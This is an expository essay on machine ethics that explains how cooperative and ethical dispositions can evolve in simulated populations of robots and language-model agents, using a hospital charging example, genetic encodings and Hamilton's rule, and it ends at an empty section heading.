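# Evolving Ethical Values in Populations of Artificial Agents

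## Three ways to give a machine an ethics

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. One way to do this without writing rules of conduct in advance is to evolve ethical values in a population of artificial agents, which are programs or robots that sense their surroundings and choose actions. Researchers fill a simulated world with agents and let the successful ones leave successors that inherit their traits. They watch whether habits such as taking turns, helping or punishing cheats arise and last over many generations.

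The wider field began with a practical worry. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) started from driverless trains, which already made split-second decisions with lives at stake. They argued that engineers build well from a clear specification, but that moral behaviour has no such specification. They put off the question of whether a machine can be truly moral and asked how to get one to act as if it were.

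### One charger, many robots

Suppose a hospital has a fleet of courier robots and one charging station. Robot A reaches the charger with 40 per cent of its battery left. Robot B arrives a minute later with 8 per cent and a tray of blood samples. Which should charge first?

A designer can write down a rule that decides who gets the charger. Under "first come, first served", A gets it. Under a utilitarian rule, which ranks actions by the total good they produce, B probably gets it, because a patient is waiting on those samples. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the best-known written principles, help only indirectly. They require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey humans and preserve itself, in that order, but they don't cover what one robot owes another. Robot A would have to work out whether a late blood sample counts as harm through inaction.

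Applying such rules is the hard part. A utilitarian robot must forecast the consequences of its actions, but Allen and colleagues point out that these are essentially limitless, so no computer can calculate them all. Designers can fall back on a set of constraints, some of which can be relaxed when they conflict. A robot built this way will behave inoffensively as long as it meets only the kinds of situation its designers predicted.

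Alternatively, the designer can collect human judgments. Nurses and porters look at several thousand charging disputes and mark who should have gone first. A neural network adjusts its weights until its choices match those of the nurses and porters, and the designer then tests it on new disputes. Nobody has to state the principle behind their answers, and there may not be one. But the network will reproduce their mistakes, and where they disagree somebody has to decide whose answer counts. Matching people may also be too low a standard. Allen and colleagues describe a "Moral Turing Test", in which a judge reads paired accounts of what a human and a machine did and tries to identify the machine. One problem they raise is that a machine could pass while behaving no better than people do.

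The evolutionary designer instead builds a simulated hospital with a hundred robots and too few chargers, and gives each robot a random tendency to push in or give way. Robots that complete many deliveries leave more copies of themselves than robots that run out of power. After several hundred generations, she looks at how the robots behave. They might queue, give way to the robot with the emptiest battery, give way only to robots that gave way to them before, or push in. If queueing spreads and the robots also start to block queue-jumpers, the population has something close to a norm, a shared pattern of conduct that its members expect of one another and enforce, though not necessarily one a nurse would approve of.

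### Top-down, bottom-up, and what the division hides

The literature usually divides these methods differently. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sorted them into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) defined the terms. A top-down system evaluates actions according to a comprehensive ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule. Bottom-up approaches rely on learning, evolution or development, in which a machine goes through stages like those psychologists describe in children. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

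This scheme groups the nurse-trained network with the evolved robots because the conduct of both develops from experience rather than from a theory. The grouping is sensible for an engineer choosing a design method, but it hides a large difference in where the machines' values come from. The network has to match human judgments and fails if it departs from them, while an evolving population need not have any such target. Wallach's wording reflects this difference. He describes bottom-up work as creating an environment in which an agent is rewarded for "behavior that is morally praiseworthy", which requires somebody to know already what deserves praise. When he turns to evolution, he mentions only agents that best meet "some criteria for fitness", and those criteria could be amoral, such as the number of deliveries made.

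A designer could use evolution to imitate people by making human approval the score. Some machines also learn without human teachers, such as a robot that tries things out and collects a reward for every delivery. The routes therefore differ mainly in the standard the process has to meet, and only secondarily in the choice of algorithm.

Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), relies heavily on this difference. Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must both respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that artificial agents normally don't meet both conditions. Many systems that get moral questions right do so by deferring to someone else's moral judgment, and designed systems in general lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen allows that some special kinds of design might escape the problem, but concludes that evolution is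 the most promising path. The motive is philosophical, since agents with their own values could offer a viewpoint from outside the human species, whereas consulting more humans is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". The argument is attractive, but it requires evolution to be much less like design than ordinary programming is, and an experimenter who builds the world, populates it and decides what counts as success still has a strong influence on the result.

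Another objection applies to both learners and evolved agents. *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* invokes the old philosophical thesis that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is. Bottom-up systems form their ethical ideas from facts they gather in their environment, so their apparent moral judgments may have no proper basis. The doubtful step for the network is from "the nurses chose B" to "B ought to go first", and for the evolved robots it is from "robots that queued left more successors" to "robots ought to queue". The robots' step looks even shakier, because the nurses were at least trying to answer a moral question.

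### The evolutionary loop

Suppose each robot in the simulated hospital inherits a single number, *g*, between 0 and 100. A robot gives way at the charger when the other robot's battery is more than *g* percentage points below its own. If A is at 40 per cent and B is at 8, the gap is 32 points, so A would give way if its *g* were 20 but not if it were 50.

1. Initial population: the program creates 100 robots, each with a random *g*.
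2. Interaction: the robots live through a simulated month, making deliveries and meeting one another at the charger.
3. Scoring: the program counts each robot's completed deliveries. This count is the robot's fitness, the score that decides how many successors it leaves.
4. Reproduction: the program draws 100 successors, choosing parents with a probability proportional to their scores. A robot with score *f* in a population whose average score is *F* can expect *f*/*F* successors. If the average is 20 deliveries, a robot with 30 expects 1.5 successors and a robot with 10 expects 0.5.
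5. Variation: each successor copies its parent's *g* with a small random change. Many programs also mix the traits of two parents.
6. Repetition: the successors replace the old population, and the program goes back to the second step.

The number *g* is a very simple heritable disposition, the part of an agent that passes to its successors and steers their conduct. Richer experiments use a set of rules or the weights of a neural network instead. The shortage of chargers creates the selection pressure, because robots with some values of *g* leave more successors than others. In this bare version, one would expect the robots that seldom give way to win, since giving way loses charging time and brings nothing back. Generosity can evolve only if something makes up for that loss. For instance, if the designer changed only the scoring, so that whole fleets competed on their combined deliveries,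 the more generous fleets might come out ahead.

Wallach had two doubts about this approach. The first was speed. Software can run through many generations in a few seconds, yet he still called evolution and learning very slow processes, and in a talk published in 2007 he added that any complex agent is difficult to evolve inside a computer. Faster machines have somewhat weakened that objection. His second doubt has held up better. He thought it unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have, or how anyone could usefully define one for a system that organises itself. A hospital can easily count deliveries, but if it could measure ethical behaviour as easily, it would have little need to evolve it.

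### Evolution is not learning in one lifetime

In the loop above, a robot that starts with *g* = 50 still has *g* = 50 when the month ends, however badly that served it. The population changes because robots with other numbers leave more successors. Learning changes the individual robot. For example, a robot might miss three deliveries after quarrels at the charger and learn to give way the fourth time. In animals, most of what an individual learns this way is lost when it dies, unless others copy it.

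Evolution and learning combine easily. For example, an agent can inherit a reward function that determines which experiences it seeks to repeat, then learn during its lifetime how to get them. The line between inherited and learned traits is also less sharp in software than in biology. Wallach noted that if one system could go through a moral education, engineers might copy its software instead of educating every other system. What that system learned would then pass directly to the next generation. Experimenters who report that a population "evolved" fairness should therefore explain what the agents inherited and what they learned.

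### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

How much ethics the charger robots would have depends on how we define an ethical agent. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) sets out a scale that the field still uses. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into it, usually for safety. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, apply general principles to it and work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

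Every robot in the hospital is an ethical impact agent, since a flat battery can delay a patient's treatment. A robot that evolved to give way is harder to place on the rest of the scale. Like an implicit ethical agent, it has reflexes that amount to a kind of built-in virtue, but no designer put them there. It is far from being an explicit agent, because a robot steered by *g* only compares two battery readings and doesn't represent fairness or need. Moor thought research should aim at explicit agents, but he left open how they might come about. He suggested conventional programming, training a neural net, or evolution by a genetic algorithm (a program that runs a loop like the one above), which is very nearly the three-way split used here. In the charger example, evolution has produced a reflex, which is still a long way from acting on a principle.

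### From virtuous robots to emergent ethics

The idea predates its recent revival. Danielson's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* traces it to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, the same two players meet repeatedly. In each round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. Axelrod then ran an evolutionary simulation on the results, and in later work he let the strategies mutate. One lesson that Danielson, a philosopher, draws is that infinitely many strategies can remain stable in the iterated game once enough players adopt them. This makes it less useful for ethicists to search for the single best principle, and they must ask which of many workable norms a population will settle on.

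In *Artificial Morality*, the book that gave the entry its name, Danielson (1992) had already built moral robots that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of such games. Danielson used them to support the claim that morality is rational and made by people, and also allowed robots to communicate, test one another's principles and copy them. Danielson is more guarded in the entry, noting that early researchers expected ethics to secure cooperation even when players meet only once, which game theorists consider impossible, and that later authors lowered their expectations.

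Sullins (2005), in *Ethics and Artificial Life*, connected the project to artificial life, the study of living systems through computer models and the attempt to create living things in software or biological material. Sullins saw two ethical uses for artificial life, modelling moral systems and creating artificial moral agents. The two uses need different evidence. A model of how human fairness arose has to resemble human history in the ways that matter, while a method for producing moral agents can ignore that history if the agents turn out well. A later book, *Evolving Ethics*, discussed simulating whole moral societies.

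Interest returned in the mid-2020s. In *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues introduced a workshop held in Singapore in January 2026, twenty years after the symposium that launched machine ethics as a subject in computer science. They described a shift from purely top-down methods towards ethics that arises by self-organisation inside societies of AI systems, which is studied by a young programme called Emergent Machine Ethics. They wanted formal verification to continue alongside it. The workshop was small, with 23 submissions and 11 accepted papers spread over both approaches.

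The evolutionary approach leaves three questions open. The first is whether a population without moral instruction can arrive at conduct general and stable enough to count as ethics. The second is how much of the result the designer puts in by choosing the dangers, the scarcities and the score. Danielson's entry calls this the main methodological criticism of all simulation, since assumptions buried in a program are hard to find and criticise. The third is whether any values that evolved without the designer putting them there would be new or useful to human beings.

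## What the simulated agents inherit

The courier robots at the charger inherited a single number, *g*, the battery gap at which a robot gives way. After a million generations, they would still differ only in that number. They could never evolve to favour a robot carrying blood samples, because *g* doesn't represent cargo, or to hold a grudge, because they keep no record of who pushed in yesterday. The format in which a program stores what agents inherit is called the encoding, and evolution can only find values that the encoding can express. Choosing an encoding therefore rules out most conceivable values before the first generation runs.

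Researchers can choose from five main encodings, listed here roughly from least to most expressive: a fixed strategy, a list of if-then rules, the weights of a neural network, a reward function, and a written instruction. Mutation (a random change in a copy) and recombination (mixing the traits of two parents) affect each encoding differently.

### Fixed strategies

The simplest thing an agent can inherit is a label. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), every agent is one of four types. A cooperator always helps, and a defector never does. A punisher gives up some of its own payoff to penalise defectors, and a rewarder does the same to reward cooperators. Mutation swaps one label for another, but recombination has no role because two labels can't be blended into a new type. Only the proportions of the four types can change, so the population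 can never produce an agent that punishes a first offence and forgives a second. This simplicity often lets researchers work out mathematically how such a population will evolve.

A slightly richer strategy depends on the previous round of the prisoner's dilemma. That round has four possible outcomes, and the agent inherits an instruction to cooperate or cheat after each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Recombination can now produce a successor that takes its response to being cheated from one parent and its response to mutual cooperation from the other. But no agent can react to anything that happened before the previous round.

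### If-then rules

A robot might instead inherit rules such as "if the other robot carries blood, give way" and "if the other robot pushed in last time, block it". The designer supplies the conditions a robot can check and the actions it can take, and evolution combines them into rules. Three yes-or-no conditions describe eight situations, so with two actions there are 2⁸ = 256 complete sets of rules. Ten conditions give 2¹⁰²⁴ sets, a number with over 300 digits. Spronck and Berendsen evolved societies of agents that followed rules of this kind.

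Mutation changes a condition, swaps an action or deletes a rule. Recombination gives the successor some rules from each parent. This can unite two useful rules, but it can also split a pair that worked only together, so that a robot inherits the rule for punishing queue-jumpers without the rule for stopping. People can read the finished rules, which makes it easier to look for ethics in them. A robot can't respond to something if its rules have no condition for it. If the designer provided no condition for waiting patients, the robots can't evolve concern for them, though they might come to favour something that tends to accompany them, such as a tray of blood.

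Some recent projects loosen this limit by having a language model write the rules as program code, which can build new conditions out of raw observations. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the model writes a program for a social dilemma and revises it based on how it performed, with every agent running the same code. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) automates the search for such programs, and the search found different kinds of cooperation depending on the measure of social welfare used. However, the changes to the rules are no longer random, because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about cooperation.

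### Network weights

A neural network turns sensor readings into an action through many weighted connections, and the agent inherits the weights. The designer doesn't have to specify the conditions for each action in advance. A large enough network can approximate almost any smooth relation between its inputs and outputs, so the robots could evolve subtle forms of deference that a designer wouldn't think to specify.

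Mutation nudges the weights up or down. Recombination is riskier for networks than for rules. Two robots can give way in the same situations even though their networks use different internal units, so a successor with half of each network may get two copies of one part and none of another. A robot can't respond to anything its sensors miss, and without some form of memory it can't keep a promise. If the weights stay fixed for life, a robot inherits only reactions that suited its ancestors, and these may be useless once the hospital moves the charger.

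### Howard and Muntean's moral classifier

Evolved networks can learn morality from people instead of developing their own. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean propose an artificial moral agent that finds moral patterns in data on how people behave and applies them to new cases, rather than following rules. Their model draws on virtue ethics, which emphasizes character over individual acts, and on moral particularism, the view that what is right depends on the details of each case rather than on general principles.

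Their companion paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, presents an agent that starts with descriptions of typical human behaviour and a set of dispositional traits. It learns to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, and in a new situation it should predict behaviour consistent with its training examples. Howard and Muntean take one of their examples from Garrett Hardin's lifeboat metaphor, in which a boat has too few places for the people in the water.

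*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes how evolution would train the networks. The program creates a population of networks, scores each on the moral problems it solves, and breeds from the best. The successors can differ in their weights, learning functions, and topology (the layout of their connections). The winning agent would have "a minimal and optimal set of virtues". To evolve the topology, Howard and Muntean consider NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds units and connections. NEAT numbers each new connection when it first appears, so that recombination can line up the matching parts of two parents. This reduces the scrambling problem.

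This proposal combines two of the routes to machine ethics by evolving networks and selecting those that best match human judgements. If one network classifies 720 of 1,000 lifeboat cases as people did and another classifies 700 that way, the first leaves more successors. A network with better moral views than the people in the data would therefore score lower wherever it disagreed with them. The networks also evolve moral judgement but not conduct, because they label lifeboat cases without ever having to decide whether to give up a seat themselves.

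Stenseke, who proposed a different design, thought the proposal was promising in theory but unworkable. He called it a computationally demanding search through infinitely many dimensions. He also noted that Howard and Muntean reported only fragmentary results, from an experiment in which networks learned to spot anomalies in moral data. Like Wallach, he worried about the goal as well. He argued that even unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee morally excellent agents, because the search is partly random and Howard and Muntean never clearly define fitness.

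### A reward function that guides learning

An agent can also inherit a reward function and learn for itself how to act. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried this in two games for five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only where others remain nearby, so a patch never recovers once the players have taken all its apples. Each apple is worth one point. A player can also give up one point to fine another player 50.

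The experiment ran on two time scales. On the fast one, each agent played games of 1,000 steps and adjusted its policy network, the network that chooses its actions, to earn more reward. The reward for player *i* had two parts:

*rᵢ* = *rᵢ*ᴱ + *uᵢ*

Here *rᵢ*ᴱ is what the player earned from the game, and *uᵢ* is an intrinsic reward that depends on the recent earnings of all five players. The program kept a running record of each player's earnings, multiplying the old record by 0.975 at every step and adding the new earnings. A small reward network with two hidden units turned the five records into *uᵢ*. An agent learned to help the others get apples if its network gave a bonus when their records rose, and to keep their earnings low if it gave a penalty.

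On the slow time scale, the weights of the reward network evolved in a population of 50. Agents had four million steps to learn. The program then copied the more successful ones, and mutation shifted some of the reward weights up or down by 0.1. Fitness counted only apples and fines, not the intrinsic reward, so a generous reward network could spread only if generosity brought in apples.

Wang and colleagues also varied who played with whom. In random matching, they drew five agents from the whole population. In assortative matching, they ranked agents by recent cooperativeness and grouped those with similar ranks. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by time spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far an agent's earnings fell below the group's average. In another design, they kept random matching but gave all five players the same reward network. This shared network evolved according to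 the group's total earnings, while each policy network still evolved according to its own player's earnings. The design was also a kind of recombination, since each reward network had to work with many different policy networks.

| Matching | Reward network | Total score in Cleanup | Total score in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
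| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by all five | As good as assortative matching with reward networks | As good as assortative matching with reward networks |

In Harvest, the group gets 400 when everyone picks as fast as possible. Social rewards alone did little because the separate reward networks evolved to be selfish under random matching. Assortative matching alone did nothing. The shared network did as well as an aversion to inequality that some of the same researchers had earlier designed by hand. The shared network worked best when it used past income. A version that used each agent's expected income was less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict it well.

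The two games also produced different values. In Cleanup, one hidden unit evolved to have almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues think it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units kept large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because the agents also had to guard against overpicking. The researchers hadn't specified this difference, but they did score shared networks on the group's total, so concern for the group was built into selection and only its form evolved. They also gave agents perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, which real robots wouldn't have. And because the reward network received only five income records, mutation could not have made an agent value honesty.

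Several later projects went back to setting the social reward by hand. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) rewards agents for answering help with help and harm with harm. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) adds a bonus for mutual cooperation. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave 64 agents six genes each. Each agent's reward included the other player's payoff, multiplied by the share of genes they had in common. The agents learned to cooperate with partners that were similar enough and to cheat the rest. The genes only marked who was related to whom. Rosseau and colleagues fixed the reward rule themselves and left evolving populations to future work.

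### Written dispositions

A language-model agent, which makes decisions using a large language model trained on human text, can inherit an instruction such as "Give way to whoever needs the charger most, unless they have cheated you". Another language model can mutate the instruction by rewriting it, or recombine two parents' instructions by merging them. The result usually still makes sense, which is far from certain when a program splices two sets of network weights. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes GEPA, a similar method that improves prompts by combining evolutionary search with written reflection on earlier runs. In the experiment *Why Are We Moral?*, language-model agents instead inherited moral types.

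A written encoding is the most expressive of the five because sentences can refer to promises, strangers, future generations and what people deserve. But this expressiveness depends on what the model has already learned from human writing. An agent that inherits only the word "Deliver" already has the human idea of a queue and has read that pushing in is rude. A written encoding therefore could never show morality arising from nothing. It also couldn't pass on a disposition that human words can't describe, or one that the model ignores.

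In some evolving populations of language models, agents inherit a choice of model rather than text. In *CoopEval* (2026), a mixed population shifts towards the models that perform better, and 90 to 100 per cent of outcomes become cooperative under the tested mechanisms for supporting cooperation. Selection is again acting on a fixed set of strategies, though each strategy is a very complicated model.

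### One act, three motives

A label, a rule list or a set of fixed weights stores behaviour. A reward function stores something closer to a value, which is what an agent treats as worth pursuing or protecting. A sentence can store either a behaviour, such as "always give way", or a value, such as "protect patients".

A robot that shares its charge with a neighbour might have inherited a reward for any rise in the neighbour's battery level, for the act of giving (like the "warm glow" that the economist James Andreoni described in people), or for repaying past help. Any of these rewards would lead it to share with a needy neighbour that has helped it before. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) draws a similar contrast with courage. An agent might save another because a rule requires it, because it leads to the best outcome, or because that is what a courageous agent does.

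An experimenter has to change the circumstances to tell the motives apart. The experimenter can first pair A with a stranger that has never helped it. A will keep its charge if its motive is to repay help, and share if it has either of the other two motives. The experimenter can then break the stranger's socket, so that the power drains away before it reaches the battery. A will stop sharing if it gains from the other robot's battery level, but continue if it gains from giving.

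The experimenter should run these tests on untrained robots that have the inherited reward but still have to learn how to act, because a trained robot might go on sharing out of habit. To distinguish a reward for giving from a reflex, the experimenter can also move the sharing cable behind a door. A robot with the reward can learn to open the door, while a robot with only the reflex gets no reward from sharing that would teach it to.

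Psychologists have similarly changed people's circumstances to study their motives. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) cites work by Daniel Batson in which people helped strangers even when they could easily walk away, which suggests that they weren't helping merely to escape their own discomfort. Researchers can also ask people about their motives, and *Reward-Mediated Individual and Altruistic Behavior* (2020) collected players' own accounts alongside their actions and scores. A language-model agent could answer the same questions, but its answers are also model output and might not match what drives its choices.

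Researchers can inspect a simulated agent's reward function directly. Wang and colleagues did this, but found that many of the first-layer weights had taken arbitrary values. Inspection therefore works best together with tests of behaviour.

### Genes and culture

In the encodings above, traits mostly pass from parent to successor. In cultural evolution, a population's practices change as its members copy and alter what others do or say. For example, a robot could see a neighbour queue at the charger and start queueing the same afternoon.

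Cultural transmission can be much faster. Suppose 1 per cent of robots queue, and their success raises the ratio of queuers to non-queuers by 5 per cent in each round of copying. For queuers to make up half the population, the ratio must rise from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. That is nearly eight years of simulated time if robots leave successors once a month, but about three months if they compare deliveries every evening and copy whoever did better. In practice the daily advantage would probably be smaller, because one day's deliveries are a poor guide to which habit works.

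Cultural copying can also be less accurate than genetic copying. A program copies genes exactly unless the researcher adds mutation, but a robot that learns by watching has to guess the rule. After a few evenings at the charger, "give way to the emptiest battery" and "give way to whoever carries blood" might look the same. If a fraction *e* of copies fail and queueing has an advantage *s*, then while queuers are rare, their number multiplies by (1 + *s*)(1 − *e*) each round. With *s* at 5 per cent, queueing spreads only if fewer than about 4.8 per cent of copies fail. Above that level it dies out, and more frequent copying makes it die out sooner. Teaching, watching several neighbours and writing rules down all reduce the error. Language-model agents can copy a text perfectly, but if each one paraphrases it, the meaning may drift, perhaps towards ideas that were common in the model's training.

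Imitation also passes on behaviour more easily than values. A robot that copies its neighbour's sharing doesn't necessarily acquire the neighbour's reason for it, and may stop as soon as the robots around it stop sharing.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues did not fully separate the two kinds of inheritance, because successors received policy networks that already contained what earlier agents had learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance. The researchers also suggest that, in humans, a shared reward network might represent a "cultural norm" that spreads when the groups holding it do well, regardless of how their individual members fare. The comparison is loose, because the program installed the same reward network in all five players at once. Human groups can't install norms this way, and their members can ignore the norms they are taught.

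## Why selection can favour helping others

In the simulated hospital, robots that seldom gave way at the charger were likely to outcompete the others. Evolutionary theorists study this problem with the donation game, in which one agent gives up an amount *c* so that another gains a larger benefit *b*. Suppose a courier robot can give up one delivery to top up a colleague's battery, and the extra charge lets the colleague make three more deliveries. Here *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, and each act of help adds two deliveries to the fleet's total.

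A free rider accepts help but never gives any. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) calculates what helpers and free riders gain when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a population of *N* agents with *i* helpers, a helper gains *b*(*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *c* on average, and a free rider gains *bi*/(*N* − 1). With 100 robots, half of them helpers, that is 0.48 extra deliveries for a helper and 1.52 for a free rider. Free riders gain more whatever the mix, so they leave more successors until no helpers remain. As the share of helpers falls, so does the fleet's average gain, from 2 extra deliveries per robot when all are helpers to none when all are free riders.

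### Five ways out

Nowak reviews five mechanisms by which selection can favour helping. In all of them, helpers receive help more often than they would by chance. For each, the ratio of benefit to cost must satisfy a simple condition.

| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | What it requires when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *b*/*c* > 1/*r* | *r*: relatedness of helper and recipient | *r* above 1/3 |
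| Direct reciprocity | *b*/*c* > 1/*w* | *w*: probability that the same two agents play another round | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *b*/*c* > 1/*q* | *q*: probability of knowing the other agent's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
| Network structure | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k*: average number of neighbours per agent | *k* below 3 |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*: maximum group size; *m*: number of groups | *n* less than twice *m* |

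The experimenter can set most of these quantities directly, for example by deciding which agents meet. The conditions rest on different assumptions and don't all guarantee the same result, even though they look alike.

### Helping relatives

Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely two agents are to share a heritable trait than two agents drawn at random. It is 1 for exact copies, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. A gene for helping can spread if enough of the help goes to other carriers of that gene, even though helping reduces the helper's own reproduction. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed this condition for kin selection as *rb* > *c*, now known as Hamilton's rule, where *b* is the recipient's reproductive gain and *c* is the helper's reproductive loss.

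One of Nowak's derivations needs only a few lines. Suppose each agent has a fraction *r* of its meetings with relatives that behave as it does, and the rest with random members of the population, of whom a fraction *x* are helpers. The average payoffs are then:

- Helper: *r*(*b* − *c*) + (1 − *r*)(*bx* − *c*)
- Free rider: (1 − *r*)*bx*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *rb* − *c*. This does not depend on the fraction *x*, so in this model helpers do better or worse by the same amount whether they are rare or common.

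With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, help spreads among full siblings (*r* = 0.5), because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than *c*. At *r* = 0.25 it doesn't spread, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Robots that meet relatives often don't have to recognise them or wish them well for help to spread. They would meet relatives often if, for example, the program placed each new robot on its parent's ward.

This simple form of the rule assumes that costs and benefits add together, so a second top-up is worth as much as the first, and the value of helping does not depend on whether others help too. Many derivations also assume weak selection, meaning that the behaviour makes only a small difference to how many successors an agent leaves.

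### Hamilton's rule in foraging robots

Biologists find the rule hard to test in nature because they can seldom measure *b* and *c*. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) note that few tests have been done, and hardly any on vertebrates that help raise one another's young. Their long-term study showed that helping at another pair's nest reduced a bird's chance of survival.

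A simulation avoids the measurement problem. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena 50 centimetres square. Each group had eight food items to push to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of *c* or give it away, in which case the other seven robots split a reward of *b* equally. A neural network with 33 inherited connection weights controlled both the robot's wheels and its decision to share.

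Waibel and colleagues set relatedness (*r*) by putting copies of the same robot in a group. Relatedness was 1 in groups of eight identical robots and 0 in groups of unrelated robots. In groups with three types of robot in the proportions 3:3:2, it was about 0.25, because the chance that any given companion was a robot's copy was one in four on average. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times. Each run had 200 groups, or 1,600 robots, and lasted 500 generations.

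The weights began at random, so the first robots shared about half of the food they delivered. Sharing then evolved as Hamilton's rule had predicted. By the end, it was common wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare wherever *r* was smaller. For example, it spread at *r* = 0.75 with *c*/*b* = 0.25, but not at *r* = 0.25 with *c*/*b* = 0.75. When *r* equalled *c*/*b*, sharing made no difference to a robot's prospects. The average stayed near one half, but separate populations drifted apart, varying more than ten times as much as in the other conditions.

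The result is impressive because the robots broke several of the usual assumptions. In two follow-up tests, 40 and 44 per cent of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, far more than weak selection assumes. In nearly 60 per cent of cases, a mutation's effect also depended on which version of another gene the robot carried. But the researchers made the payoffs additive, with a shared item worth the same however many other robots shared, so the experiment couldn't test the rule where help works only in combination. The experiment showed when an available form of altruism spreads, but the robots didn't have to evolve the ability to share because the researchers had given each one an output for it.

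Other robot experiments also found that relatedness favours helping. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a review, describes earlier work in which Waibel, Floreano and Keller gave robots small tokens that one could push alone and large tokens that needed several. Unrelated robots went for the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones together at some disadvantage to themselves. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports ten simulations of robots paired with strangers and ten of robots paired with their own copies, all without memory of the past. Helping rose to high levels between copies, but robots paired with strangers helped less often than they would have by accident, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

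### Repeated meetings and reputations

Unrelated agents can still cooperate if they are likely to meet again. In the repeated game, the probability of another round is *w*, so two agents play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. The standard helping strategy is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

If *w* = 0.8, the robots play an average of five rounds. With *b* still 3 and *c* still 1, two tit-for-tat robots each earn 2 per round, or 10 in total on average. When a tit-for-tat robot meets a free rider, it loses 1 in the first round and then stops helping, while the free rider gains 3. Two free riders earn nothing.

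A population of tit-for-tat players is evolutionarily stable against a few free riders, because free riders earn 3 from each tit-for-tat partner while tit-for-tat players earn 10 from one another. But a population of free riders is also stable, since a lone tit-for-tat robot earns −1 from each free rider while free riders earn 0 from one another. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat starts to gain only when it makes up more than one-eighth of the population. The condition *b*/*c* > 1/*w* therefore ensures that tit-for-tat can resist free riders once it is common, but doesn't explain how it became common. By contrast, when the conditions for kin selection, network structure or group selection hold in Nowak's simplified models, helpers do better than free riders whatever the proportion of each.

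The calculation also assumes that the robots make no mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat robots fails to help because its cable slips, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the cycle continues. Because such accidents happen, a more forgiving version can evolve. When its partner has just failed to help, it still helps with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or two times in three with these numbers. Another successful strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Nowak considers it better than tit-for-tat at maintaining cooperation, though worse at starting it among free riders.

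In indirect reciprocity, agents rely on reputation instead of a shared history. A robot helps unless it knows that the other robot is a free rider, and *q* is the probability that it knows. Agents that never meet twice can therefore still cooperate, provided that information about their conduct spreads. The payoffs have the same form as those of direct reciprocity, with *q* in place of *w*, so Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, count four basic mechanisms instead of five.

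The simple formula does not specify what earns an agent a bad reputation, which is difficult to decide. For example, if robot A refuses to help robot B, a known free rider, it is unclear whether A has done wrong. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) let rules for judging agents evolve in a model with competition between groups. Under the rule that emerged, agents earn a good reputation by helping the good or refusing the bad, and a bad reputation by refusing the good or helping the bad. A would therefore keep its good reputation by refusing B and lose it by helping. Most mathematical models of reputation also assume that everybody is either "good" or "bad". Nowak noted in 2006 that nobody had produced an exact analysis of the realistic case, in which reputations come in degrees and observers with private information disagree about the same agent.

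### Neighbours and groups

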